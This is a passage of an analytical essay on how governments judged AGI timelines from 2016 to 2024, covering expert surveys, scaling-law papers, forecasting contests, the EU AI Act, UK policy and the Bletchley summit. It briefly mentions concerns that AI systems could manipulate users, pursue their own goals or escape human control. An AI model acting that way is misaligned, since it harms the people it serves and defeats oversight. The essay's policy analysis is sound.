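Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely" was close to this, though a little too confident. If they meant what "highly unlikely" means on the British yardstick, they were giving AGI a 10% to 20% chance by 2036. Among researchers asked directly about the next 20 years, the median answer was 10%, which is within that range. The averaged forecast is higher because the minority who expected AGI soon raised the average but had little effect on the median.

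The Council's phrase "at least decades" is harder to defend, because it implies that AGI had no serious chance of arriving sooner. An official who read only that phrase would not have known that some specialists thought AGI could arrive within ten years.

### How people reacted at the time

MIRI called the report "very promising", and highlighted that the Council acknowledged the debate about AI risk and supported long-term research. MIRI had more reason than almost anyone to object if the White House was ignoring clear evidence that AGI was near. It may have been pleased that the White House had discussed the subject at all, but its reaction suggests that "decades" did not seem like a serious mistake in 2016, even to people who worried about AGI.

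MIRI excerpted responses to the White House's 2016 request for information, and most of them gave officials little reason to expect AGI soon. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI. Another professional group put it decades away and thought it might never come. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that "over the very long term" it would be important to build systems that shared their users' values, and suggested public funding so that work could start early. OpenAI's chief executive would be one of the European Commission's sources in 2025, but Goodfellow's 2016 response did not warn officials that AGI was near.

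Some AI researchers thought the White House had taken AGI seriously enough, or was right not to dwell on it. In his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh praised the White House report because it "wisely ignores" the idea that AGI will surpass and supplant humanity. He called progress in AGI disappointing and saw no sign of improvement in the foreseeable future. His main criticisms concerned more immediate problems, such as how slowly society might adjust to job losses.

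The AI researcher Bill Hibbard made the clearest complaint from the other side in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). The Council had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He reasoned that minds have a physical basis, so technology will eventually produce better ones, and that AI will then do every job better and more cheaply than people can. He suspected that the officials were knowingly understating the impact to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence. He wanted the public to have a right to know what all advanced AI systems are for and how they work.

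Hibbard's essay is stronger on the scale of AGI's effects than on when AGI would arrive. Its argument from the physical basis of the mind would have been just as sound in 1956, so it cannot show that "decades" was wrong. Hibbard was more perceptive about the near term. He expected people to adopt talking machines as constant companions and worried about how the machines could manipulate them.

The Lords faced a similar complaint in 2018, when The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* focused mainly on what the committee had left out and mocked the idea that only a fantasist would fear superintelligent machines.

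### Was "decades" reasonable?

The White House's view in 2016 that AGI was decades away was reasonable as a central estimate. It agreed with the most careful survey of the time, which the White House had not seen, and was more cautious than the survey it did have. Officials who repeated the estimate until 2019 were not behind expert opinion either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. The large change came in the 2023 survey, which put the date at 2047.

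The researchers' forecasts now look too slow in at least one field, mathematics. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of routinely proving publishable theorems by about 2059. By 2026 AI was solving research-level mathematics problems. Officials could not have known that this forecast would fail so badly, but they had good reason to doubt precise dates from anyone, and the Council acknowledged this in its footnotes. It should have included that doubt in its main forecast by saying "probably decades away, with a small chance of much sooner," which would have described the evidence better.

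Under the cost-loss rule, even a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years would have justified cheap precautions such as funding safety research and tracking milestones. The Council recommended both. By contrast, the Lords largely set AGI aside, eleven months after Grace and colleagues had published an estimate of a 10% chance of AGI by 2025.

The late-2019 survey also contained a sign that the long-range forecasts might be out of date. According to Horowitz, researchers now expected several nearer-term milestones sooner than before, but had barely changed their date for human-level AI.

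## 2020 to 2022: the scaling results and what governments did with them

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported the first of the results that critics accuse governments of ignoring. Researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University trained language models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. The error fell so regularly as the models grew that a short equation could describe it.

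### The power law of 2020

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30, and one that always assigns it 50% has a loss of 0.69.

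Suppose a developer has an amount of computing power C and divides it well between a bigger model and more training. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss L then follows a power law:

L = (k / C)^0.050

The constant k depends on details such as how the developer splits text into tokens. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times more computing power, the same increase that Macon-Cooney and colleagues later projected for a single decade.

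The pattern held across a hundred-millionfold range of computing power, and the internal layout of a model, such as its number of layers, made little difference. Both facts made the result useful for forecasting. A laboratory could train small, cheap models, extend the trend line, and estimate the error of a model not yet built, without counting on any new idea.

Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that the line had to flatten eventually, because even a perfect model could not predict every word. Their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, so they expected the law to fail by then, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten. They left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide abrupt changes in ability.

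### GPT-3 and learning from a few examples

Four months later, OpenAI partly answered the question about useful tasks in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The paper presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the power law, even with a hundred times more computing power than the trend had previously covered.

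The way people could use GPT-3 was more surprising. Until then, developers usually had to retrain a language model on thousands of labelled examples before it could do a new task well. With GPT-3, a user could put a few dozen examples in the prompt and the model would continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. Given examples this way, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, better than models trained specifically to answer such questions from memory. It solved 65.2% of a set of analogy problems from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, on which the average applicant had scored 57%. People who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

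By May 2020, a single AI method was close to doing the work of several specialised ones, which the White House's 2016 report had listed as a milestone.

The arithmetic results show why the scaling laws were an incomplete guide to capabilities. GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10%. Memorising can't explain much of this, because Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 additions in the training data. The loss had improved smoothly between the two models, and an official could not have predicted from the power law that the larger one would be able to add.

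An official could also have found plenty of reasons for doubt in the same paper. GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right and could not spell words backwards. It chose the correct ending for short passages 79.3% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. Some researchers had recently concluded from slow progress on a reading test that ever more hardware and data were "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues cited that view and then reported that GPT-3 had beaten the test's previous record by 18 percentage points. Experts did disagree about scaling in early 2020, but within months the sceptics had lost one of their better pieces of evidence.

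### The formula of 2022, with a worked example

In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replaced the 2020 equation with a more informative one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term, 1.69, is the error that even an ideal model would have, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training.

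The computing power needed for training is roughly 6 × N × D. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with more computing power should increase N and D in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times more should multiply each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The calculation below starts from Chinchilla, the model they built to test their findings.

| | Chinchilla | With ten times the computing power |
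|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | about 221 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | about 4.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable error | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Error from limited training | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.86 |

The total loss falls by only 4%, but most of it is unavoidable. The part developers can reduce falls from 0.247 to 0.175, a 29% drop. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. These figures are less exact than they look, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and disputed the published margins of error.

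The new formula also corrected a mistake in how developers used computing power. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Developers largely followed this advice, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the resulting models were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and had a quarter of the parameters, yet it did better on a wide range of tests. A government that judged progress by model size would have seen Chinchilla as a step backwards.

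### From prediction error to a date for AGI

To get an AGI date from either equation, a forecaster has to estimate how fast computing power will grow and decide what loss, if any, would amount to AGI. Two officials in 2022 who accepted the DeepMind formula and expected computing power to grow tenfold in two years would both have predicted a loss of 1.86 in 2024. Their AGI dates could still be decades apart if one thought that such a model could do most office work and the other thought that no text predictor ever would.

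The scaling equations weakened the White House's 2016 argument, which rested on decades of failed attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones. By 2020 researchers had a method that became more general as they spent more on it, and they had seen no sign in their measurements that the trend was slowing. A careful reader should have given more weight to early dates for AGI, without necessarily moving the central estimate far.

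### How outside forecasters moved

People who forecast AI as a hobby or for prizes had good reason to notice the scaling results, so their forecasts are a useful benchmark for judging officials. Most of those forecasts changed surprisingly little at first.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published shortly after GPT-4's release in March 2023, traced the history of Metaculus's two main AGI questions. In early 2020, the median date for weakly general AI, a single system that could pass a set of tests including the SAT's mathematics section, was 2050. About two years later, after the release of GPT-3, it had moved only eight years, to October 2042. Over the following year it fell to January 2026. Over that same year, the median for the stronger version, which also requires skills such as assembling a car, fell from mid-2057 to October 2031.

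Some of the change may reflect who was answering, because the number of forecasters on the Metaculus question about weakly general AI grew from about 20 to 747. But the median on that question had already fallen to 2028 by the end of October 2022, before ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so the shift was not simply a reaction to ChatGPT.

Forecasters also failed to foresee how much they would change their minds. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first…* (Tamay, 2020), a Metaculus question that opened in July 2020, asked users to predict what date the best forecasters would give for AGI two years later. The users' combined answer was May 2035, but the date those forecasters gave was June 2030.

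A contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tested shorter-range forecasts, which people can check. In August 2021 his research group offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June 2022. He reported the outcome in *AI Forecasting One Year In*:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
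| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters did not expect AI to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected it so soon. The record score came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so they would have looked much more accurate if the deadline had been one day earlier. Even so, progress was faster than good forecasters thought likely. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning that the group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a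 higher score in 2026.

Steinhardt suspected that a typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, though his evidence was mostly anecdotal. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI could do. An official who consulted researchers in 2021 would probably have heard something similar.

The contest is good evidence that people underestimated progress on knowledge and reasoning tests. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because competition mathematics is a narrow skill and the systems improved more slowly than expected at resisting altered images. Not everyone responded by expecting AGI soon. In another tournament, experienced forecasters with strong records gave about a 1% chance, as of October 2022, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The Metaculus median for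 weakly general AI that month was 2028. The two questions set different standards, but the gap is still large, and a minister could have found respectable support for either view.

### The case that governments were late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, almost eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, with strict requirements for uses it considered high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules specifically for models with many uses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*, the EU's member states had to add a new section for them to the draft in 2022.

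The omission is weaker evidence of the Commission's beliefs than critics suggest. Regulating uses is a defensible approach, and a company that turned GPT-3 into a tool for screening job applicants could still have fallen under the high-risk rules. The Commission may have known about general-purpose models and thought these rules were enough. But the draft depended on somebody being able to name a system's purpose in advance, and few-shot learning had just made that much harder. It also put the main duties on whoever supplied the finished application, who might be unable to examine the underlying model.

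Four months after the Commission's proposal, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments were failing at the more basic task of measuring AI systematically, and relied instead on meetings with experts that were too slow and irregular. They cited the paper by Kaplan and colleagues as evidence that some progress was predictable, and compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips that had helped governments plan ahead. They predicted that without better information, AI would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

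Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic and had worked on the GPT-3 paper, so he knew the evidence unusually well and had a commercial interest in how governments responded. His proposal with Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, was modest. They suggested starting with small pilot projects and did not want governments to have special access to companies' internal information. As an example of what governments could do, they cited the US standards agency, NIST, which in 2019 had published tests of more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups.

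Most of Whittlestone and Clark's examples were immediate problems such as deepfakes, biased software and online radicalisation, and they mentioned "increasingly capable, broad-purpose systems" only briefly. Their paper shows that most governments had no way to check a forecast about AGI, whether it came from a laboratory or a sceptic, but it didn't warn that AGI was near and so can't show that officials ignored an obvious forecast. Monitoring costs so little that it would have been worth paying for even if AGI had seemed very unlikely, so most governments' failure to do it is difficult to defend. The need remained five years later, when *The Closing Window* (2026) again urged governments to track AI capabilities, this time by making companies report them.

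### Words, money, staff and rules

Britain is the clearest counterexample to the claim that governments ignored AGI until 2023. In its *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, the UK government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the "unforeseeable changes" it would bring. A non-aligned system is one that behaves differently from what people intend or want. Two government departments issued the strategy together, so this was an official position.

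The statement still falls short as a forecast because it gives no date or probability. "Long term" could mean 2035 or 2100, and the sentence may have been only a planning assumption.

Ministers also promised that the Office for AI, an existing government unit, would coordinate work on assessing long-term risks, and that the government would take a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI", much as Whittlestone and Clark had recommended the month before. The government planned to set up "horizon scanning" for AI safety within six to twelve months, and put its work on catastrophic risks in the slowest category, for twelve months and beyond. The passage on AGI includes no budget, staff numbers or new rules for developers. The government did not create a taskforce to act on these commitments until a year and a half later.

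In the United States, the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), an independent body that Congress had set up, delivered its final report in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work told Americans that they had "not yet grappled" with how profoundly AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. Schmidt had previously run Google, so this is also an early case of an industry figure shaping official expectations.

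The commission treated AI in general as urgent, which is different from expecting AGI. *AI in Context*, a chapter of NSCAI's report, described the current wave of AI as one in which engineers train models for specific problems by giving them examples. That was a fair account of most AI in 2021, but few-shot learning had begun to make it out of date. Some of the commission's advice was still very relevant to general systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) reported that the commission wanted NIST to provide and regularly update standards, performance measures and tools for judging AI models. But the commission could only make recommendations, and Congress and the agencies had to supply the money, the staff and any rules.

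The US government took much stronger action on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. These binding rules cost American companies sales. They also fit the scaling results, because if computing power determines how good a model can be, limiting a rival's chips limits its AI. By the DeepMind formula, a country with only enough computing power to train Chinchilla could reach a loss of 1.94, while a competitor with ten times more could reach 1.86.

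The controls, though, are very weak evidence that Washington expected AGI. The Commerce Department said it imposed them because China could use the technology for advanced weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. An official who believed that AGI was ten years away would probably have supported them, but so would one who had never thought about AGI and was worried about missiles and surveillance. The controls do show that by late 2022 the government considered large-scale computing a strategic resource and was willing to make sacrifices to act on that judgment.

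The EU's member states reached their common position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. That was too soon for ChatGPT to have been the reason for the new title on general-purpose AI. Under the Council's text, some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose ones. But according to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a separate implementing act would have to specify how, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The text was only a negotiating position, so it did not yet impose duties on anyone.

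By "general purpose" AI, the EU meant something very different from "general intelligence". *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) illustrated the category with speech recognition software and with image recognition that a company might build into a face-recognition system. The member states had noticed that the same software could end up in many products, a real regulatory problem that they could recognize without having any view about AGI. Their amendment is good evidence that the EU had begun to correct a gap in its draft before the public excitement over ChatGPT, but weak evidence that it had understood the scaling results.

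How late governments were depends on whom they are compared with. They were years behind Gwern, who was already arguing for scaling. A government that changed its view in the spring of 2023 was about a year behind Metaculus forecasters, who had read much of the same public evidence but changed their forecasts mostly in 2022. Governments' delay in monitoring was longer and harder to excuse.

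## 2023: from ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the British government, urged a minister to act quickly on large language models. Four months later, some of its members followed up with the council's briefing *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). They wanted Britain to build its own capability in foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and imagined using them to tutor pupils and summarise patients' records. They did not warn that AGI was near, and wrote that foundation models "do not display the type of intelligence expected from humans".

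### The white paper and the taskforce

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the UK government set out its policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Technology secretary Michelle Donelan explained there that the government did not intend to introduce new laws at first, because legislating too early could burden businesses. Her department also wrote that language models had developed "beyond expectations" in four years, and that researchers could not agree on how foundation models worked or even on what they could do.

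AGI appears in a box about a proposed central team for monitoring AI risks. The team would cover "high impact but low probability" risks, and the department gave existential risks from AGI and biosecurity risks from AI as examples. The passage doesn't define AGI or give a date for its arrival. The low probability refers to the catastrophe rather than to AGI itself, so a minister who thought AGI likely by 2035 could have signed it. The government had already said in its 2021 strategy that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, and its written position had barely changed eighteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

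A researcher quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, found the passage encouraging. It was sensible as a planning assumption, since monitoring costs little. But the official in charge of AI regulation did not know the risk team's budget when a House of Lords committee asked for it in November.

Much more money went to a taskforce on foundation models, which ministers announced in March. They committed an initial £100 million in April, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and wanted the taskforce to pursue both the opportunities and the safety of the new systems. In the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had sat on the AI Council, remembered a narrower original question, which was whether Britain should have language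 models of its own. She said the taskforce had since "gone off on safety", in what she called the "March pivot".

In September, Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, told the Communications and Digital Committee that developers had increased the computing power behind a model about 100 million times in a decade, and that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion. He thought another millionfold increase in computing power was possible within ten years and expected "pretty breathtaking capabilities" to follow. If he had to choose, he would call language models underhyped. His argument relied on the scaling trend, and most of it would have been just as strong in 2021.

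By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million committed for the rest of the decade. Its first job was to test the most advanced models. Sam Cannicott, a senior official, told the Lords that only the industry could do this work at the time and that the government was building "the capability to have an independent view". Governments had lacked that capability since at least 2016, so the institute was a bigger change than anything ministers had written about AGI.

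### "Whether and when": the October papers

On 26 October, six days before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented a three-part report on advanced AI. He described this as "being honest with people about the risks", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Two of the parts dealt with AGI, and neither was government policy. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Communications and Digital Committee that one, the main discussion paper, was "a sort of call to arms", while the other, an annex by her own staff at the Government Office for Science, was "a piece of honest brokerage".

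The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, reported that several leading companies believed they might build advanced general-purpose agents within the decade. It also reported that in some surveys the median researcher gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035, and that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect it within twenty years. The two findings are compatible, since someone can give human-level AI a 15% chance by 2035 and still not expect it by 2043. The paper included the early dates, which the White House had left out of its main forecast in 2016, and warned that critics had questioned the surveys.

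Their description of the goal, agents that would "perform most economically valuable tasks better than human experts", was less independent. It is OpenAI's definition of AGI with a few words changed. A government can use a company's definition without accepting its forecast, but its officials are then planning for the company's goal.

In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the UK's Government Office for Science defined AGI more broadly, as human-level or better performance "across most cognitive tasks". It found "widespread divergence of opinion" among researchers about "whether and when" AGI might arrive. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, estimates of when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts officials consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, or said never, and several at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within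 five to ten years. The office also said that AGI was "not inevitable" and that focusing on it might not be productive, because a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything.

They also wrote that many of those who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and that such incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. "Highly likely" means 80% to 90% on the government's probability yardstick, which they printed with the annex. They thought it "almost certain" that the leading models would improve over the next few years, but gave no yardstick phrase for the arrival of AGI.

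This is strong evidence against the claim that officials in 2023 simply adopted the industry's expectations. They did consult the industry heavily. Nine of the 50 people the Office thanked by name worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. But the Office also thanked Michael Wooldridge, whom the Lords had cited in 2018 in support of their sceptical view of AGI.

The Office also wrote five scenarios for 2030. In one, a large company launches a service that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, AI disappoints and investors turn to fusion energy and quantum computing. The Office stressed that these were not predictions. It deliberately left out benign futures so that policymakers could test their plans against difficult ones.

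Some readers took the report as a prediction anyway. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong, whose company Aligned AI worked on making AI systems follow their users' intentions, said the government had made "the bold claim" that AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. But officials had written that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, and that many experts thought one highly unlikely.

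### The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration

On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the US government when they were training the most powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly 170 times the number used to train DeepMind's Chinchilla.

The order contains no date for AGI, but its threshold makes sense only if computing power is a fair guide to how dangerous a model might be. The White House was therefore treating the scaling trend as reliable enough to base a rule on, which it had not done in 2020 or 2021. It could do so without deciding whether the trend led to AGI.

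Two days later, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They didn't forecast AGI either. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023), participants in the summit's session on losing control of AI thought existing systems were relatively easy to control because they needed prompting and usually failed at long plans. They thought future models would probably be better at planning and at acting in the world.

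### Researchers changed their forecasts too

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again in October 2023, so its results are a good check on what officials were writing that month. The 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, after hardly changing between 2016 and 2022.

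By this standard the October papers were neither late nor inflated. The new date fell well within the annex's range of 2040 to 2068. The discussion paper's "more than 10%" by 2035 looks cautious, because a straight line between the survey's two points gives about 26% by then. Officials could not have known this, since AI Impacts did not publish the results until January 2024.

Some of the 13-year change may reflect a different mix of people, because the 2022 survey had recruited from only two conferences. The wording of the question also mattered as much as it had in 2016, and researchers still gave a far later date for machines being able to do every job. But that date had also moved, from 2164 to 2116, so researchers expected AI sooner than before whichever question they answered.

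### What changed the government's mind?

On 28 November the Communications and Digital Committee put this question to Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. Baroness Stowell, its chair, pointed out that ministers had emphasised opportunity in March and safety once the taskforce existed. Camrose replied that safety and innovation were not really alternatives. When she pressed him to admit a change of emphasis, he said, "I do acknowledge that." He said the white paper's tone, "if not the substance", had perhaps favoured innovation at the expense of safety. He added that much of what the government had said since then had naturally been about safety, because it had been building the institute and running the summit.

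This explains why ministers were talking about safety but not why they had decided to build an institute and hold a summit. Camrose did not mention a test result, a forecast or anything else the government had learned about AI since March. McLean, who appeared an hour earlier, was asked whether Britain had warning indicators for catastrophic AI risks and said it could not have them yet. She could describe in detail how a case of swine flu might become a pandemic, but nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps from existing AI to a catastrophe.

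Several people close to events thought the government had reacted to a popular product and famous names. Hall recalled that the white paper came out when ChatGPT was "causing such a stir", Elon Musk was calling for a six-month pause and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was leaving Google. She remembered "a lot of hype, a lot of scaremongering". Jeremy Silver, head of the technology centre Digital Catapult, told the same hearing that the risks were not necessarily much greater than before. He thought people were alarmed because the system used ordinary language and was available to far more people. The Record also reported that Downing Street launched the taskforce after ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI, though the timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT prompted the launch.

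The government's own citations are stronger evidence for this account than anyone's recollections. To show that progress would probably continue, officials used two charts from 2022, one of falling prediction error from the DeepMind paper and one of abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew. They also cited Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling paper in the annex. If this research was good reason for concern in October 2023, most of it was already good reason a year earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

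GPT-4's test results, however, were new. Officials noted that GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 ranked in the top 11% on the mathematics section of the SAT but in the bottom 20% on a harder school competition. There was reason to discount such scores, since some test questions may have been in the training data, and language models became worse at planning when researchers replaced key names in a problem with random ones. Even so, the scores showed progress since 2020, when GPT-3 had struggled with four-digit addition.

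A working system can also be a good reason to believe in a trend that experts dispute. Suppose that at the start of 2023 an official gave a 30% chance that scaling would keep producing broadly useful abilities, and that results like GPT-4's were four times as likely if this was true as if it was false. Those results would raise the official's odds from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%. An early believer who started at 90%, as Gwern might have, would rise only to 97%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a large change of mind in 2023 need not have been an overreaction. The charge that governments updated too late is about the 30% starting estimate, which this calculation doesn't justify.

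ChatGPT's popularity was weaker evidence than GPT-4's results, since having millions of users doesn't make a model more intelligent. It was still some evidence, because those users make it easier to raise money for the next model, and Hogarth's forecast depended on that money. The discussion paper included an estimate that keeping up the recent growth in computing power beyond 2030 would mean spending hundreds of billions of pounds on a single training run, and a successful product made spending on that scale easier to imagine.

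The prominent warnings are harder to assess. Hinton's carried some weight because he was an expert who had just left the industry, but Musk, as Hall pointed out, was starting his own AI company.

The researchers' survey also counts against a purely political explanation. AI researchers had been able to read the scaling papers since 2020, and most had far more expertise than ministers, yet their combined forecast date also moved little until 2023. Either that year's new evidence was persuasive, or the publicity around ChatGPT affected experts as well as politicians. The survey doesn't show which, but the officials' timing looks ordinary compared with the researchers'.

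### Had the advisers missed it?

Macon-Cooney and colleagues blamed the government's advisory bodies for not picking up large language models, or the transformer design behind them, "until ChatGPT was headline news", in a passage quoted by DIGIT. They wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, which last met on 21 June 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Council*.

Hall rejected the criticism. She told the Lords that the Council had written to the minister about language models and had been planning a British capability before ChatGPT appeared. She may well be right about those discussions, but the letter came just after ChatGPT's release. The critics have the better case on the documents, but only narrowly, because the Council wrote within weeks and ministers took until March to announce a taskforce.

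Camrose told the Lords it would be unfair to say the Council had failed, and blamed its structure. It met every quarter, so the department was "always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the previous one". Whittlestone and Clark had made much the same complaint in 2021. The government replaced the Council with a pool of experts it could consult as needed. In October Hall said she had heard nothing from it since the summer.

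### Did the summit serve the large companies?

Some critics thought the new emphasis on safety suited the firms that already led the field. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and former member of the AI Council, warned the Lords in September of a "very serious danger of regulatory capture". He said large technology companies did not want newcomers to disrupt them, and so preferred closed systems to openly released models that anyone could build on. He accepted that there were also genuine security arguments for closed models. Hall objected to the government's priorities. She thought it should be regulating face recognition, a mature technology, and dealing with deepfakes. She was confident that AI would not wipe out humanity in her lifetime.

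Stowell asked Camrose how he would avoid regulatory capture. He replied that the government would have failed if the only companies to succeed in AI were those that had succeeded before. He said large firms had dominated the Bletchley guest list only because they were "the closest to producing frontier AI models". He promised smaller companies better access to skills and computing power. He had not made up his mind about openly released models, because they help new firms compete but could also put dangerous abilities in the wrong hands.

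His answer about the guest list is accurate but misses part of the criticism. The government had chosen frontier AI as the summit's subject, defining it as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, and very few companies made those. A summit on face recognition or deepfakes would have had different guests. The choice was still defensible, because officials understood the abilities of the largest models least. The Government Office for Science had itself warned that market concentration could be a greater danger if the makers of a few closed models had too much influence over the rules.

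The government also relied on the same companies to cooperate. The leading laboratories had voluntarily agreed to let it test their models. Camrose said the evidence needed for a good law on frontier AI did not yet exist anywhere in the world. The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen to a business that declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the business might be breaking an existing rule and that, if it wasn't, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate.

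## The House of Lords report of February 2024 and how its forecasts have fared

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Camrose and McLean in November 2023 and set out its own view the following February in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It examined how language models were likely to develop over the next three years and how the government should respond. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and visited Google. Its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, whom the Lords had also relied on in 2018.

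The committee made predictions with time limits and said how likely several of them were. Its three-year forecast period ends in February 2027, so a reader in December 2026 can judge most of them, at least provisionally.

The peers compared language models to the invention of the internet, and thought that far better models were possible within three years. But they complained that the government's priorities had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

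The peers' main evidence was a timeline of the taskforce becoming the AI Safety Institute during 2023. The taskforce's work on encouraging AI adoption went back to the department. Ministers also closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which, like the AI Council, had a broader remit. The peers argued that these changes would eventually harm safety too. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai had told them that people often learn the skills most needed in AI safety by working on commercial models.

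The timeline shows that ministers had changed what they talked about and whom they asked for advice, but their spending was less lopsided. In the government's April reply, Donelan (2024) listed £1.5 billion for computing infrastructure, £290 million for skills and £100 million for the institute. These sums cover different periods, but even the institute's planned budget for the rest of the decade is much smaller than the sum for computing. The criticism therefore applied more to the government's speeches than to its spending.

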